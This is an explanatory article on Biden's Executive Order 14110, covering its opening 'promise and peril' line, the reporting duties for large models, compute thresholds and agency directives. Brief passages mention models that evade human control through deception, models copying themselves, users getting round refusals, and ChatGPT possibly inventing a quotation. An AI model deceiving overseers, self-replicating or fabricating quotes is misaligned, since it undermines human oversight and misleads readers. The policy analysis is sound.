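# "AI holds extraordinary potential for both promise and peril": the opening line of Biden's Executive Order 14110

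## The opening sentence and how it was quoted

US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on October 30, 2023. The order required companies to report to the government on the largest AI models they were building, and it gave federal agencies many tasks in fields as varied as biological weapons, visas and housing. President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. Reporters, lawyers and universities often summed up the order with its first sentence, that AI "holds extraordinary potential for both promise and peril".

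An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch, the part of government the president runs. Congress does not vote on it. It must rest on powers the president already holds under the Constitution or an existing law, and a later president can revoke it. The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), shows some of these limits. Section 3(a) leaves independent regulatory agencies out of its definition of "agency". One of these is the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer fraud. Biden instructed the ordinary departments but only "encouraged" the independent agencies. Under Section 13, all the work depends on applicable law and available money, and the order gives nobody a right to sue the government over it.

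The order affected companies indirectly, through federal agencies. Biden instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from AI developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that presidents have used in wars and in the COVID-19 pandemic. The law firm White & Case wrote in *Biden Executive Order seeks to govern the “promise and peril” of AI* that the order applied "primarily and most immediately to federal agencies", with one important provision for the developers of large models.

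### Why Biden signed it in October 2023

In July 2023, before the order was issued, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) voluntarily agreed to test their systems before release, protect them from theft and label AI-generated content. In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2023) announced the agreement and said that more executive action would come "in the weeks ahead" and that new laws would have to follow.

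At the end of October, Congress was still in the early stages of debating those laws, while the European Union was close to finishing its own. On the day Biden signed the order, the G7 group of large economies agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. A British summit on AI safety, which Vice President Kamala Harris was due to attend, was two days away. Biden could issue an order without Congress. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who led the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, told the Associated Press (AP) that the administration was "stepping up to use the levers it can control".

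The same AP report, *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), has the best account of Biden's motives, though it comes from his staff. Biden thought the government had reacted too late to social media and did not want to repeat the mistake. His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, recalled Biden saying, "We can't move at a normal government pace." The deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of recording. Reed also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with Biden at Camp David, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine and kills the crew, and said it gave Biden more to worry about. Four days before the signing, a meeting to settle the final text was scheduled for half an hour and lasted 70 minutes.

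### The sentence in print and at the signing

The Federal Register, the government's official journal, printed the order on November 1, 2023. Section 1, headed "Purpose", begins:

> Artificial intelligence (AI) holds extraordinary potential for both promise and peril.

Biden also had to send Congress a copy, because part of the order used emergency economic powers. That second official printing, Biden's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, has the same sentence. The version in wide circulation, "AI holds extraordinary potential for both promise and peril", shortens the first three words to one. The meaning survives, but anyone who puts the line in quotation marks should use the longer form. (As English the sentence is a little loose. Promise is already a kind of potential, so "potential for promise" is close to saying the same thing twice. Presumably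 the drafters liked the two p's.)

Biden did not say this sentence at the ceremony where he signed the order. Biden's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), the official transcript, covers the whole East Room ceremony, including Harris's introduction, and neither of them used the word "peril". Biden read only the order's title aloud, at the signing table. The closest line in his speech was plainer: "To realize the promise of AI and avoid the risks ...". He then stumbled, breaking off after the word "not", and insisted instead that AI had to be governed.

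Boak and O'Brien quoted that sentence with "risk" in the singular, the form many readers will know, but the official transcript has "risks". Their report also paraphrases Biden as saying, before the signing, that AI carries "tremendous potential as well as perils". The report rightly leaves those words out of quotation marks, since they are closer to the order than to his speech, but a reader could still think Biden mentioned perils in the speech.

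The speech gave more everyday examples of promise and peril than the order did. Biden's examples of promise were weather forecasts, the Webb space telescope and the phone maps that find commuters the shortest way home, and later cancer research and climate change. His examples of peril were social media that AI makes more addictive for teenagers, hackers who use AI to find flaws in software, and scammers who copy a relative's voice to ask for money. He also joked about his reaction to seeing a deepfake, a convincing AI forgery, of himself: "When the hell did I say that?" The speech also included chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which the opening section of the order leaves out.

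The speech went further than the order in one place. Biden said the order would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used". The order required companies to report what they were doing and what their tests had found, but it had no approval step.

### What the two nouns stood for

"Promise" and "peril" are vague words, and the rest of Section 1 fills them in. It says responsible use of AI could help solve "urgent challenges" and make the world more prosperous, productive, innovative and secure, but gives no disease, scientific problem or industry as an example. The sentence on peril is longer and much more concrete. Irresponsible use could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, push workers out of their jobs or weaken their position in them, and reduce competition. Risks to national security come last in the list.

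Both sentences are about how people use AI. Responsible use brings the benefits and irresponsible use brings the harms, most of which are old ones that AI might "exacerbate". The section's closing paragraph makes the same point, that AI "reflects the principles of the people who build it", of the people who use it and of the data that goes into it. This account leaves out systems that do damage without anyone misusing them, like the one in Biden's film.

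Human extinction is also missing, and the word "extinction" appears nowhere in the order. The order comes closest to the subject a few pages later, when it defines a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general model that could pose a serious security risk. Such a model may be one that can evade human control through deception. That clause matters for the company rules, but it is weak evidence that the first sentence warns about the end of humanity, because the drafters listed what they had in mind directly below that sentence and put fraud first.

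Section 1 connects the promise and the peril by stating, without arguing for it, that harnessing AI for good "requires mitigating its substantial risks". This makes safeguards a condition of getting the benefits, whereas a critic of regulation would count them as a drawback to weigh against the benefits. The section then calls for a joint effort by government, business, universities and civil society, and gives the governing of AI "the highest urgency" because the speed of progress "compels the United States to lead". The last lines are confident and rather patriotic, with Biden writing in the first person that Americans are "more than capable of harnessing AI for justice, security, and opportunity for all".

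After the opening, the word "peril" never appears again in the order's 36 printed pages. "Promise" appears once more, in section 7.3(d), which says people with disabilities should "benefit from AI's promise while being protected from its risks". The risks in that passage are that a system might treat people unfairly because of how they walk, move their hands or direct their eyes. The passage only encourages a small federal body, the Architectural and Transportation Barriers Compliance Board, to consult the public and give advice. For danger, the order usually uses the word "risk", which occurs dozens of times.

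### The same contrast in Biden's speeches

Biden had been pairing AI's benefits with its dangers for months before the order, usually in plainer words. On April 4, 2023, he described the day's topic as "the opportunities and the risks of artificial intelligence" (*Remarks by President Biden in Meeting with the Presidents Council of Advisors*, 2023). In San Francisco on June 20, he spoke of "AI's enormous promise and its risks", according to the transcript at The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents. The Los Angeles Times quoted part of that phrase in its headline the same day, *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has ‘enormous promise’* (2023).

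Biden garbled the idea in his July announcement, saying that AI brought "an enormous promise of both risk to our society" and to the economy and national security, "but also incredible opportunities". His wording made the risk part of the promise. The Japan Times (2023) paraphrased this as AI's "enormous" risk and promise. Later in the announcement, Biden put the idea clearly as "Realizing the promise of AI by managing the risk".

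The word "peril" appeared in September, six weeks before the signing, when Biden (2023) said in *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City*: "Emerging technologies, such as artificial intelligence, hold both enormous potential and enormous peril." The sentence in the order is very similar. It uses the same verb, keeps "both" and "potential," and replaces "enormous" with "extraordinary." The order's drafters may well have reworked the UN line, although phrases like these are common enough that two writers could reach them separately. In the UN line, "potential" refers only to the good side of AI, while in the order it covers both sides and "promise" refers to the good one.

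The UN address may also explain Biden's stumble at the signing. In September he told the General Assembly that people had to "govern this technology, not the other way around". In October he began the sentence the same way, but after "not" he switched to "there's no other way around it". He seems to have started repeating the September line and lost it halfway. If so, the remark that AP quoted was the first half of a warning about AI governing people, a worry that does not appear in Section 1 of the order.

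Two official versions of the State of the Union address of March 7, 2024 differ in their wording about AI's promise and peril. The written text that Biden sent to Congress, printed by the U.S. House of Representatives as House Document 118-94, has a list of bills for Congress to pass that includes "harness the promise of A.I. and protect us from its peril". According to the official White House transcript, Biden said in the chamber, "Harness the promise of AI to protect us from peril." Replacing "and" with "to" and dropping "its" makes AI the means of protection and leaves the peril unspecified, whereas in the written text the peril is AI's own.

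Broadcast audio agrees with the transcript. The clip that Connecticut Public (2024) aired in a radio interview the next day includes the words "to protect us from peril". The transcript's editors inserted White House corrections in brackets where Biden misspoke elsewhere in the address, such as "GTB" for "GDP", but they inserted none here. The spoken version is therefore the correct quotation of what Biden said that night, while the House document gives the text the speechwriters had prepared.

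The prepared text is the better guide to what Biden meant. He next called for a ban on AI voice impersonations, which makes little sense if he meant that AI would protect people. Listeners also understood the line as it was prepared. The Center for AI Policy's *Statement on the 2024 State of the Union* (2024), from an advocacy group that wanted stricter rules, welcomed a call to protect people "against the perils of AI". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford University computer scientist who was in the audience, met Biden afterwards and remarked that AI had never before featured in a State of the Union speech. Li told Connecticut Public that Biden replied, "yes, and we have to keep it safe".

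Biden's *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2024), the last UN address of the presidency, made the same contrast in different words. The International Business Times' *Biden Warns Of AI 'Risks' During Final Speech To UN General Assembly* quoted Biden as saying that some developments "could make our lives better" but that AI "also brings profound risks". Biden's examples were darker than those in Section 1 of the order, adding deepfakes, new pathogens and bioweapons to disinformation.

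### Who quoted the line, and for what

Most people who quoted the sentence used it as a label for the whole order. White & Case put "promise and peril" in a headline and described a balance between the two as the order's organizing principle. The firm's lawyers contrasted the order with the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by how risky they are. In their judgement, the order placed "near-equal emphasis" on developing the benefits and containing the risks. This is partly fair, since the order has long passages on research, recruitment and small business. But its title and Section 1 give more weight to the risks. The words "safe", "secure" and "trustworthy" in the title all concern safeguards, and Section 1 lists the harms in detail but uses only four adjectives to describe the benefits.

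CU Anschutz, the medical campus of the University of Colorado, focused on the words "promise" and "peril". Its article noted that the order ran to 13 sections, but that these two words in the opening line "strike at the challenge presented by AI". The article then explained them using the sentences that follow in the order, which connect promise with prosperity and security, and peril with fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation. This is probably the most faithful of all these uses because it reads the opening line in context.

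In the magazine of the Society of Women Engineers, Landers opened with the quoted phrase and turned it into the aims of fostering the promise of AI and minimizing its "perceived peril". Landers added the word "perceived", which makes the danger a matter of opinion, as it is not in the order. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published comments by its experts beside excerpts from the order (CNAS, 2023). The excerpts begin with the opening sentence, quoted word for word.

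Others borrowed the line without attributing it. On the day of the signing, Azhar (2023) began *White House Issues Executive Order for AI*, a report for the trade site BigDATAwire, with "Artificial intelligence has great potential, for promise and peril", and in the next sentence warned of "societal harm and mass destruction". Section 1 of the order mentions societal harms but not mass destruction, although later parts deal at length with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

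One variant is unreliable. A law firm's note on JD Supra, a site that publishes legal briefings, opens with the Biden administration "observing" that "Artificial intelligence offers enormous promise and great risk". The sentence is in quotation marks in the note, but it appears in neither the order nor the signing remarks. It resembles Biden's June phrase about "enormous promise" and risks, and the July remarks less closely, so it may have started as a paraphrase that someone later put in quotation marks. ChatGPT may instead have made it up. According to its last line, the note was partly generated by ChatGPT and prepared for publication with its help, and language models are known for producing plausible quotations that nobody said. The note doesn't contain enough information to tell which explanation is right.

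The note has a second slip of the same kind. It lists seven AI companies that had "already pledged their support for the Order", but those companies had pledged to follow a set of voluntary commitments in July, three months before the order was issued.

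## What the order required of companies

Section 4.2 of the order sets out the requirements for AI companies. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from them under the Defense Production Act.

Companies that developed, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models" had to report on three subjects. The first was their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. The second was who owned and held the model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, and how the companies kept those weights secure. The third was the results of red-team testing, meaning structured attempts to find a system's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the companies had done about the problems they found. Separately, any person or organization that acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster had to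 report its location and computing power.

The red-team results were supposed to follow testing guidance from NIST, the government's standards institute, but NIST had not written it yet. In the meantime, companies had to report any tests they had run on four dangers:

- helping non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- finding software flaws and building attacks on them
- using software to influence "real or virtual events"
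- the possibility that a model could copy or spread itself

A company that had run no such tests would have had nothing to report under this interim rule, because section 4.2 required companies to report results but not to run the tests.

### Which models counted

Section 3(k) defines a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means learning from data without human labels. The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters and work across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

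The definition gives three examples of such tasks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. Or it might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation. Because the list begins with "such as", other serious risks could count too.

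A model met the definition even if it had safeguards to keep users from its dangerous capabilities. For example, if a chatbot refused to discuss pathogens but the underlying model could give expert help with them, the model still counted. This makes sense for a reporting rule, since users sometimes get around refusals, and anyone who steals the weights may be able to remove the safeguards.

### The compute thresholds

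A developer often can't tell before training whether a model will have dangerous abilities. The order therefore used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a rough proxy for those abilities. The Commerce Department was supposed to set the technical cut-offs for reporting and keep them up to date. Until it did, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

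For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. The lower threshold fits the definition rather badly, because such models may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters, and their data is not obviously "broad". The drafters seem to have worried enough about biology to cover them anyway.

The interim line for a computing cluster had three parts. The machines had to be in a single data center, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had to have a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. At that maximum, the cluster would reach the general reporting line for models in

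10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or a million seconds, which is about 11.6 days. Real training runs never reach the theoretical maximum. At 40% use, the same run would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The cluster rule therefore picked out owners who could train a reportable model in roughly a month. The same cluster could pass the biological line in 1,000 seconds at full speed, or about 42 minutes at 40% use.

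Probably no publicly released model crossed the general line while the order was in force. In September 2024, Commerce wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that the line "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". It relied on a count by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used to train AI models. The count identified 81 models above 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general line, and another 86 that might be. The first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimated training compute above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, according to its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order.

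The duty may still have had an effect before then. The order covered planned and ongoing training as well as finished models, and xAI very likely did at least part of the work on Grok-3 while the order stood, since companies release models some time after training them. Epoch AI's data also leaves out models that companies never revealed.

The line did not stay out of reach for long. Epoch AI later estimated that xAI had trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the threshold. In its May 2025 report, Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above the line by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed threshold that once caught almost nobody would by then catch a crowd, unless officials raised it. (The EU's AI Act uses a lower line, 10^25, to identify models that pose "systemic risks".)

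### What Commerce did in 2024

Commerce gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also surveys defense industries. On January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Akin Gump's client note *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), dated the same day, reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had described the plan at a Stanford University event.

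Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that the government had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" reports. By October, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), companies had told Commerce about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. The public never saw these reports because the Act makes them confidential.

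The order required reports "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not supply. On September 9, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. Its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), quotes Raimondo as saying that AI "holds both tremendous promise and risk", close to the order's first sentence. The text of the proposed rule calls the January survey mandatory, though the press release calls it a "pilot", which could suggest that answering was optional.

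Under the proposed rule, a company would email BIS every quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any new computing cluster above the reporting threshold, that it had under way or planned for the next six months. A notice due on April 15, for example, would cover plans up to October 15. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing further to report would still have to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting.

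BIS kept the general threshold for models but proposed changing the other two. For clusters, it proposed raising the network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the single data center requirement, perhaps because developers can link several sites for one training run. It left biological models to a separate survey.

BIS estimated that the reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. It thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". If 15 companies reported, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time. If five did, each would spend 1,000 hours. BIS did not show how it reached the total, so it's best read as a rough guess.

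The notice also wrongly lists four subjects on which section 4.2(a)(i) "mandates" reports from developers. The order lists only three. BIS added the fourth, "other information" about safety, reliability or national security risks, which would have let it ask about almost anything relevant to a model's safety.

### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

Biden also wanted to know when foreigners rented American computers to train powerful models. He used a different law for this, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. The emergency he relied on was declared in 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad.

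Section 4.2(c) required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud providers would report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce set its own test, a model counted if its training required more than 10^26 operations and took place on a computing cluster above the order's threshold. Providers would also have to bar foreign resellers from offering their services unless the resellers submitted the same reports. Unlike the developers' reporting duty, these duties could not begin until Commerce had finalized a regulation.

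The Bureau of Industry and Security published its draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, on January 29, 2024. The draft combined Biden's reporting duty with a plan for identity checks from an order Trump had signed on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office. Cloud providers would have to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and verify the identity of foreign customers. They would have to keep the records for two years after a customer closed or last used an account.

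A provider would break the rule if it failed to report a foreign training run that it knew or should have known about. BIS could infer knowledge from evidence that a provider had deliberately avoided learning the facts. Violations could bring civil penalties, or criminal penalties if intentional.

Some of the objections predated the draft. When Commerce asked for comments on the identity checks in 2021, some respondents predicted that skilled attackers would evade them. Others warned that restrictions on foreign accounts would send business to cloud companies abroad. BIS responded by letting each provider design its own checks, leaving out national identity numbers and offering exemptions to providers with good security practices. This lowered the cost to honest companies but did little about attackers with convincing fake documents. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a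 Washington think tank, supported the goal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but argued that the proposed solutions would be ineffective.

Neither the cloud rule nor the reporting rule was final when Trump revoked the order.

### What the order did not require

News reports often made the order sound stronger than it was. Zahn (2023) wrote in *Biden executive order imposes new rules for AI*, an ABC News article, that companies had to test their products and share the results before consumers could use them, and that the government could force a company to improve or abandon a product if the results were worrying.

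Section 4.2 gave officials no power to stop a release. It created no license, and it gave Commerce no authority to approve a model, delay it or order changes. The order left the regulation of models for later. In Section 4.4, for example, Biden asked the Secretary of Homeland Security for a report with recommendations on "regulating or overseeing" models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction, which suggests that officials did not already have the power to stop a release.

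The order also set no deadline for sharing test results before a release. Companies had to report "on an ongoing basis", and even under BIS's proposed quarterly calendar, a company could have tested and released a model between two reporting dates. The misreport has some truth in it, because companies had to report planned training, so the government would usually hear about a large model months before the public did, though it would not necessarily see the test results before the release.

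The White House probably caused much of this confusion. Zahn quoted its statement that the measures would ensure that AI systems were safe "before companies make them public", and Biden made a similar promise at the signing. The order itself refers to reducing risks before systems "are put to use", but only in section 2, among the principles agencies were to follow.

Zahn made a similar mistake about watermarks, which are hidden markers that let people identify AI-generated content. He wrote that a new standard would "codify" them, though the same article later explained that the industry guidance amounted to suggestions. The order did not require any company to watermark its content. Section 4.5 told Commerce to report on the available methods and then write guidance, and told OMB, the White House budget office, to issue guidance on labeling the government's own content. Fortune (2023) correctly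 reported on the day of the signing that Commerce would "issue guidance to label and watermark" AI-generated content.

### Objections to the reporting duty

The technology industry was divided over the order. NetChoice, a coalition of trade associations and technology firms, condemned it as a "red tape wishlist" that would stifle innovation and investment, while Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called it "another critical step forward". *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, quotes both. The "red tape" complaint seems exaggerated for section 4.2, since BIS expected at most 15 companies to qualify. It fits the order as a whole better, given its long list of studies, guidelines and plans.

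CSIS expected companies to object that the reports would leak trade secrets. The Defense Production Act offers some protection because it bars officials from publishing the information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defense. It offers less protection against hackers. BIS called the data "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it.

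The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, attacked the order more broadly. Its *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage* warned that companies could end up needing "many layers of bureaucratic permission slips" before launching a product. The order did not require such permission, but R Street was mostly predicting what would come next. It feared that agencies would gradually turn voluntary guidance into "a sort of back-door regulatory regime". That fear is harder to dismiss, because Biden asked for recommendations on regulating models, and BIS added to the reports a subject that the order had not listed.

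Sarah Kreps, who directed Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, had the opposite worry. In Zahn's article, she praised the order for recognizing "both the promise and perils of AI" but found no "enforcement and implementation mechanism". Section 4.2 names no penalty for a developer that fails to report and relies on the Defense Production Act for its legal force.

The main legal dispute was whether the Defense Production Act authorized the order's reporting requirements. Congress passed the Act so that American industry could supply the national defense, and R Street argued that the order "stretches" it. Critics could reasonably question whether a chatbot's test results are relevant to military supplies.

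Commerce replied in the Federal Register notice that the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether industry can support the national defense. It said that makers of aircraft, spy satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to keep up with foreign rivals, so the government had to know who was building such models and whether the supply was adequate. The government also had to know whether the models were reliable, since an unpredictable one could kill people in a military accident, and whether an enemy could sabotage them. Commerce said it asked about biological weapons and self-copying because the government had to prepare for enemies who used such models.

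This argument is strong for the January survey, because the Act explicitly mentions industry studies. It is weaker for quarterly reports with no end date, which look more like supervision than a study. Commerce answered that AI changes too fast for a single study to stay accurate. The argument would be weaker still for a licensing requirement, since a power to collect information does not obviously include a power to forbid a product. That may be one reason Biden's drafters asked only for reports.

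## What the order told federal agencies to do

The rules for companies fill one subsection of the order, and even those are formally instructions to the Secretary of Commerce. Nearly everything else concerns what the government itself had to do. *By the Numbers* (2023), a line-by-line analysis from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counted 150 requirements, with more than 50 federal bodies in charge of them. The president's own offices led 25 and the Commerce Department led 24. The most common topic was hiring and retaining AI specialists, with 21 requirements, since agencies needed such people for much of the other work.

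Section 2 sets out eight principles for agencies to follow. They cover safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. Sections 4 to 11 assign tasks under these principles, one section for each, in the same order.

### How a directive works

A typical directive names an official, sets a task and gives a deadline in days, counted from October 30, 2023. One of the shortest directives, section 4.3(a)(ii), gave the Secretary of the Treasury 150 days, until March 28, 2024, to publish a report on how financial institutions could manage the cybersecurity risks of AI. About 72% of the requirements in Stanford HAI's count had a deadline, and 94% of those deadlines fell within a year.

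Some tasks had to wait for others. For the labeling of AI-generated content, Commerce had 240 days to write a report and another 180 to issue guidance, after which OMB had 180 more to issue its own. If the agencies had used all the time allowed, the last step would have come 600 days after the signing, on June 21, 2025, five months after the order was revoked.

How much an official had to do depended on the verb. "Shall" is a command. "Shall consider" obliges an official to think about something and leaves the decision open. For example, section 5.1(b) gave the Secretary of State 120 days to "consider" a program that would let skilled foreign workers renew their visas without leaving the country. The Secretary could have considered it, decided against it and still complied. (In fact the State Department started a pilot.)

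The phrase "is encouraged to" imposes no duty, and Biden mostly used it for the independent regulators. In one sentence of Section 7.3(c), the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development "shall" issue guidance on tenant screening and the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau "is encouraged to" do the same. The wording for the Federal Trade Commission is weaker still, since Section 5.3(a) encourages it "to consider, as it deems appropriate, whether to exercise" powers it already had.

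Regulators sometimes did what Biden had encouraged. The White House later listed a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule against discrimination by home-valuation software among the order's results. But regulators had proposed the rule months before the order, so the rule is weak evidence that the encouragement worked.

Even a plain "shall" could not give an agency a new power or a bigger budget, because of the limits in section 13(b).

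### Directives to promote AI

University researchers often can't afford the computing power that AI companies use. Biden gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing, data and models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) confirmed that the foundation did so, with 10 federal agencies and 25 outside partners. The White House said more than 150 research teams in 34 states had received access by October 2024.

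The Secretary of Energy had 120 days to set up a program aimed at training 500 new researchers by 2025. The White House's one-year report describes this work as under way and repeats the target, but doesn't give the number of people trained.

Section 5.1 aimed to attract AI experts from abroad. It gave the Departments of State and Homeland Security 90 days to take steps to speed up visa processing for people coming to work on or study AI, and gave Homeland Security 120 days to publish a guide to the available routes in several languages. Other directives required the Department of Veterans Affairs to hold two competitions for healthcare tools and the patent office to explain who counts as the inventor when AI contributed to an invention.

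Biden also wanted civil servants to use the technology. Section 10.1(f) discourages agencies from imposing "broad general bans or blocks" on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It advises them instead to restrict particular services after assessing the risks, and to give staff secure access at least for experiments and low-risk routine work.

### Directives to guard against harm

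Section 4 contains the longest set of safeguards. Homeland Security had 180 days to complete its assessment of AI and weapons of mass destruction. The Defense Department had 120 days to commission a separate study of biological risks by the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

The order used federal research funding to put pressure on suppliers of synthetic DNA without regulating them. Laboratories can order custom DNA from these companies, which raised the worry that someone might order the genetic material for a dangerous pathogen. Section 4.4(b) gave the White House science office 180 days to write a framework that would "encourage" suppliers to screen both the sequences and the customers. Agencies that fund biological research then had another 180 days to require their grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed it. A supplier could ignore the framework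 and still sell to buyers without federal money, but it would lose federally funded customers.

The civil-rights directives covered criminal justice and public benefits. The Attorney General had a year to report on AI in sentencing, bail, parole and policing. Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024) lists that report among the final deliverables of the first year. The Secretary of Agriculture had to tell states how to use automated systems in benefit programs, including when applicants could appeal to a human reviewer.

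### Three directives and what came of them

Section 4.1(a) gave NIST 270 days to write a "companion resource" on generative AI for its existing AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations. NIST asked for public comments in December 2023, published a draft on April 29, 2024 and released the final *Generative AI Profile* on July 26, the deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) says the profile covers risks that are unique to generative AI or that generative AI makes worse. The profile lists 12 of them, including confabulation (confident false statements), help with weapons and leaks of private data, and suggests more than 200 voluntary actions in response.

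The same section required NIST to establish guidelines for red-team testing within 270 days. On the deadline, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) declared every 270-day action complete, but the new guidelines on the misuse of dual-use foundation models were a draft for public comment. Whether a draft counts as "establishing" guidelines is debatable.

OMB's memorandum had more force, at least inside the government. Section 10.1(b) gave OMB's director 150 days to issue rules on how agencies use AI, and the memorandum, Young's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), came out on the last day, March 28. Each agency had 60 days to appoint a Chief AI Officer. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to put "minimum practices" in place for AI that affects people's rights or safety, as Mondaq's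 *OMB issues memo to guide agency use of AI* reported. An agency that missed that date had to stop using the system unless it got an extension or a waiver.

The order had already outlined these practices, which include checking data quality, testing for discrimination, telling people that AI is in use, monitoring the system after launch, and offering human review of decisions that go against someone. The order also told OMB to name uses that agencies must presume to affect rights or safety. This was sensible, because an agency could otherwise have avoided the safeguards by deciding that its own software was harmless.

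The third directive, section 4.6, concerned models whose weights anyone can download. Publishing weights helps researchers and small companies, but it also lets users remove a model's safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back. Biden gave Commerce 270 days to consult the public and send him a report with recommendations. The White House said on July 26, 2024 that the report was ready, and Commerce's telecommunications agency published it on July 30, after receiving hundreds of comments. The agency concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at the time, but it did not rule out later restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks and build the capacity to act if they grew.

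### The security memorandum and the AI Safety Institute

Most of these rules did not cover military and intelligence systems. For those systems, section 4.8 gave White House officials a 270-day deadline to send the president a draft National Security Memorandum. Biden signed the final memorandum on October 24, 2024. It directed agencies to adopt advanced AI for national security while protecting human rights and democratic values, and it required a separate framework for managing the risks.

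According to the White House, the memorandum also served as a "formal charter" for the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST that tested advanced models. The institute does not appear in the Federal Register text of Executive Order 14110, although people often say the order created it. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute on November 1, 2023, two days after the signing, according to Stanford HAI's tracker. Harris presented it in Britain around the same time.

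The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute to help carry out the order, and the institute took on much of NIST's work under section 4.1. The order itself created two other bodies, the White House AI Council and an "Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board" to advise Homeland Security. The institute's role in carrying out the order and the board's similar name make it easy to assume, wrongly, that the order also created the institute.

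### How much agencies finished, and when

The White House reported complete success at every stage. In October 2024 it said that agencies had finished on schedule every action due in the first year, "more than one hundred in all". That total fits Stanford HAI's count quite well. If 72% of 150 requirements had deadlines and 94% of those fell within a year, the number due was

150 × 0.72 × 0.94 ≈ 102.

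The claim therefore left out nearly a third of the order's requirements, which had later deadlines or none.

Outside checks were less favorable. Of the 21 requirements due within 90 days, Stanford HAI could confirm that 11 had been fully carried out. It found eight in progress and no conclusive public evidence on the other two. At 180 days, Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* confirmed 49 of the 69 requirements the White House had claimed were complete, or 71%. These counts cover only what outsiders could verify, so they probably understate what agencies did. Homeland Security, for instance, had good reason not to publish assessments of weak points in power and water systems. It is less clear why the Department of Transportation gave so little public evidence that it had set up a working group.

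The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, could see internal documents and interview officials. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined 13 requirements on management and hiring and found them all fully implemented as of June 2024. However, GAO had chosen requirements with clear deliverables, which are the easiest kind to complete.

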